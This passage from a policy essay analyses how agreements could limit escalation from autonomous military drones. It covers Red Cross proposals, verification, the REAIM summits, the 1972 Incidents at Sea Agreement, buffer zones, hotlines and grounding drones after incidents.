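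In Ukraine, the restriction on targets would have protected propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the ban on targeting people would have ruled out the reported test near Bakhmut, where drones attacked whatever they saw. Such rules can also limit escalation by preventing civilian deaths, which the victims' governments find hard to ignore.

But neither rule would have saved the four soldiers at the border, because a gun truck is military by nature and the drone was looking for vehicles rather than people. The Red Cross evidently doesn't mean its ban to cover every crewed vehicle, because its list of acceptable targets includes tanks. That list is also a poor guide to which attacks are safe in a crisis. Hitting a warship or a military radar endangers few civilians, but it could widen the war, especially if the radar also serves nuclear forces.

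Humanitarian law was not meant to control escalation; it limits how armies fight and leaves governments to judge whether a lawful attack is wise. The technical requirements in the draft would probably do more for escalation control than the headline bans. A commander who must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects will tend to use it over a smaller area and for a shorter time, and a duty to keep people in control could preserve the ability to recall the weapon. A treaty aimed at escalation would go further, and might cap the number of attacks a force can make without new orders, forbid autonomous attacks on anything connected with nuclear weapons, and make permission to attack expire when a drone loses contact.

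### Checking software

Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than Cold War limits on missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but an autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors who read the code would therefore know little about what the drone would do even a day later. A government could also comply in peacetime, store the autonomous version on a server, and load it on the first day of a war. CNAS expects the shift to software to make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength, although better intelligence analysis might have the opposite effect.

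Weak verification matters most when cheating brings a large military advantage. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of two rivals and an arms race is worth 1 to each. If only one side cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If cheating can't be detected, each side does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

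Now suppose that the honest side catches a cheat in time with probability d and builds the same weapons, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d on average, or 4 − 3d. This is less than 3, the value of restraint, only if d is greater than 1/3. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a ban needs a high enough chance of detection. That chance was high for missile silos but may be close to zero for a software update, in which case a ban would depend on each government's own laws and its fear of a leak.

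The 1995 ban on blinding lasers faced less of this pressure because few armies thought they needed such lasers, but armies facing heavy jamming need drones that can finish an attack on their own. CNAS also notes that restraint often collapsed during wars in the early twentieth century, even when both sides had wanted it.

A treaty can affect armies that intend to obey it by giving their lawyers and testers a reason to refuse a weapon, and by giving suppliers a common specification. But it is most effective at restraining governments that already worry about breaking the law.

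### Standards of conduct

Shared standards avoid part of this problem by letting each army keep its weapons. In February 2023, the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not legally binding. It asks states to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The second request is the most relevant to escalation. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* (Vergun) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. Endorsing states set up working groups, but the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025. The United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn.

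The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, records how support for the summits' non-binding documents has changed.

| Summit and document | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
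| The Hague, 2023, "Call to Action" | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024, "Blueprint for Action" | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026, "Pathways to Action" | 40 by late February | No | No |

Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 signed the declaration during the summit. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Some states that did not sign were unsure where relations between Washington and Europe were heading, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports. Others disliked its more concrete principles. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an analyst's view that China objects to the vagueness of "responsible use" and to rules that might lock in the lead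 of countries that moved first.

American policy has changed more than China's. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI, but a year later it voted against a similar one, joined only by Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States warned of a "global governance regime" that would control both the technology and American forces. In 2026 it did not attend the three-day UN meeting on military AI.

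Standards like these could make accidental escalation rarer, because better-tested weapons make fewer errors. Rivals also have a selfish reason to share testing methods, since each is safer if the other's drones work properly. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue this work whether or not Washington and Beijing take part. That seems sensible for raising standards, but it does little to help in a crisis between those two countries, which have stopped signing such documents. The 2026 document also omits the permanent dialogue that an expert commission had recommended, which might have been useful after an incident.

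### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had refused to endorse the Seoul document, mainly because of similar language. The Lima statement was therefore a small change in what China would agree to in public.

The two governments' promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control does not define control. An officer who approves a launch because software reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence is still a human making a decision. The promise covers no other decisions, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. It is believable mainly because neither leader would gain much by breaking it.

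Nuclear powers seem less willing to turn the principle into an obligation. RSIS points out that in 2025 they all either voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. The 2026 REAIM document also left out a recommended treaty on the subject.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that some collided. Aircraft flew low over ships, and crews aimed guns at each other in mock attacks. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which aimed to make such encounters safer but didn't limit any weapons.

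Under the agreement, ships must keep well clear of each other, and a ship watching another must not endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Captains announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two navies exchange information through their attachés, and their officers meet every year to review what went wrong.

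This kind of agreement is easy to verify, because the crew on the other ship can see a violation. It also doesn't require either navy to give up anything it would need in a war. The regular meetings let officers deal with a complaint before ministers have to defend their country's honour over it. The agreement could not settle political disputes, though. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to sail.

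Rules about behaviour transfer well to drones. If armed drones must stay 500 metres away from the other side's vehicles, a drone at 300 metres has broken the rule whether a pilot or software flew it there, and an overnight software update can't hide the violation. The rule against aiming could be even more useful, because the clash at the border began when a crew turned its machine gun towards the drone.

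Other parts depend on sailors. The term "well clear" works because captains share a sense of what it means. Software usually needs a specific distance, and if a rival knows that the limit is 500 metres, it can keep a truck 501 metres away all night. CNAS wrote in 2021 that people can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while machines can't. Language models can now interpret such a sentence, but the classifier on a small drone can't, and nobody has shown that a language model would apply it reliably in a crisis. Drones would also need signals that the other side's software can read and that an enemy can't forge.

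Drones of one type share their faults, so an agreement for autonomous weapons would also need to require a government to ground every drone of the type involved in a serious incident until it had found the cause. The 1972 text doesn't contain this duty.

### Notices, closed areas and hotlines

The border government could notify its neighbour that armed drones will patrol a certain stretch of the border on Tuesday night and that they respond to any weapon aimed at them. The neighbour could check that the drones flew at the announced time and place, but not what software they carried. Its truck crews would know to leave their guns alone, which might have prevented the four deaths. The considerable military disadvantage is that the neighbour would also learn where to put its jammers. Worse, a faction that wants the talks to fail would learn exactly how to provoke an attack. Giving only the place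 and time would reduce this danger but also make the warning less useful. An attack outside the announced hours would probably look more deliberate than if there had been no notices.

A simpler agreement would keep autonomous weapons out of a defined area, such as a five-kilometre strip. Radar can show that a drone is inside the strip but not whether it is autonomous, so the two sides would have to keep out all armed drones. Such a limit is as easy to recognise as the rivers and borders that Schelling thought made good limits in war.

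India and China have tried something similar with firearms. In 1996 they agreed not to open fire within two kilometres of their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in June 2020, they used clubs and stones. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died, but neither side fired and the fighting did not spread. The agreement didn't prevent the clash, and the fighting may have stayed small for other reasons, such as both governments' wish to avoid a war. But the case suggests that a rule about weapons can hold on a tense border even after people have been killed. An army fighting a full-scale war would be unlikely to accept such a rule. Jamming could also make a drone stray into the strip, so an agreement covering drones would need to state what happens then.

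States can set up a hotline without verification and while giving up almost no military advantage. Washington and Moscow did so in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when their leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive. A hotline can't help with an exchange that is over in 18 seconds, but it could help with one that widens over half an hour, provided that the caller has useful information and the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

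### Making an error believable

Suppose the border government does get through and apologises, saying it never wanted the attack. In the earlier example of a crisis, the neighbour had good reason to put the probability of a deliberate attack at 91 per cent, because there were 200 deliberate attacks for every 20 mistaken ones. If a government always apologises after a mistake and does so nine times in ten after a deliberate attack, 180 of every 200 apologies follow deliberate attacks, so an apology lowers the probability only to 90 per cent.

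Grounding the drones gives the neighbour stronger evidence, because the government has to give something up to do it. If a government would ground its drones after 90 per cent of its mistaken attacks but only 10 per cent of its deliberate ones, there would be 20 deliberate attacks for every 18 mistaken ones among those followed by grounding. The probability that the attack was deliberate therefore falls to 53 per cent. That is still too high for the neighbour to trust the government, but it might persuade ministers to wait a day. An agreement that requires grounding would also make a refusal conspicuous. Even if the neighbour suspects a trick, grounding leaves fewer drones in the air to attack it.

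Before each patrol, a government could also give a neutral country a digital fingerprint of the drone's software and settings, which would reveal nothing about their content. After an incident, the government could hand over the files, and anyone could check that they matched the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had changed the files since the fingerprint was made, but not that the drone had used them. Handing over the files would also reveal how the weapon works, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

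In the gun truck case, accurate records would make matters worse, because they would show that the drone had worked as designed. An incidents agreement should therefore apply whether or not a weapon malfunctioned. It could require the same steps after any lethal attack across the line, starting with a call within the hour, a halt to all armed patrols and a meeting between officers from both armies. The border government could then begin to calm the crisis before convincing anyone that it had never wanted the attack.
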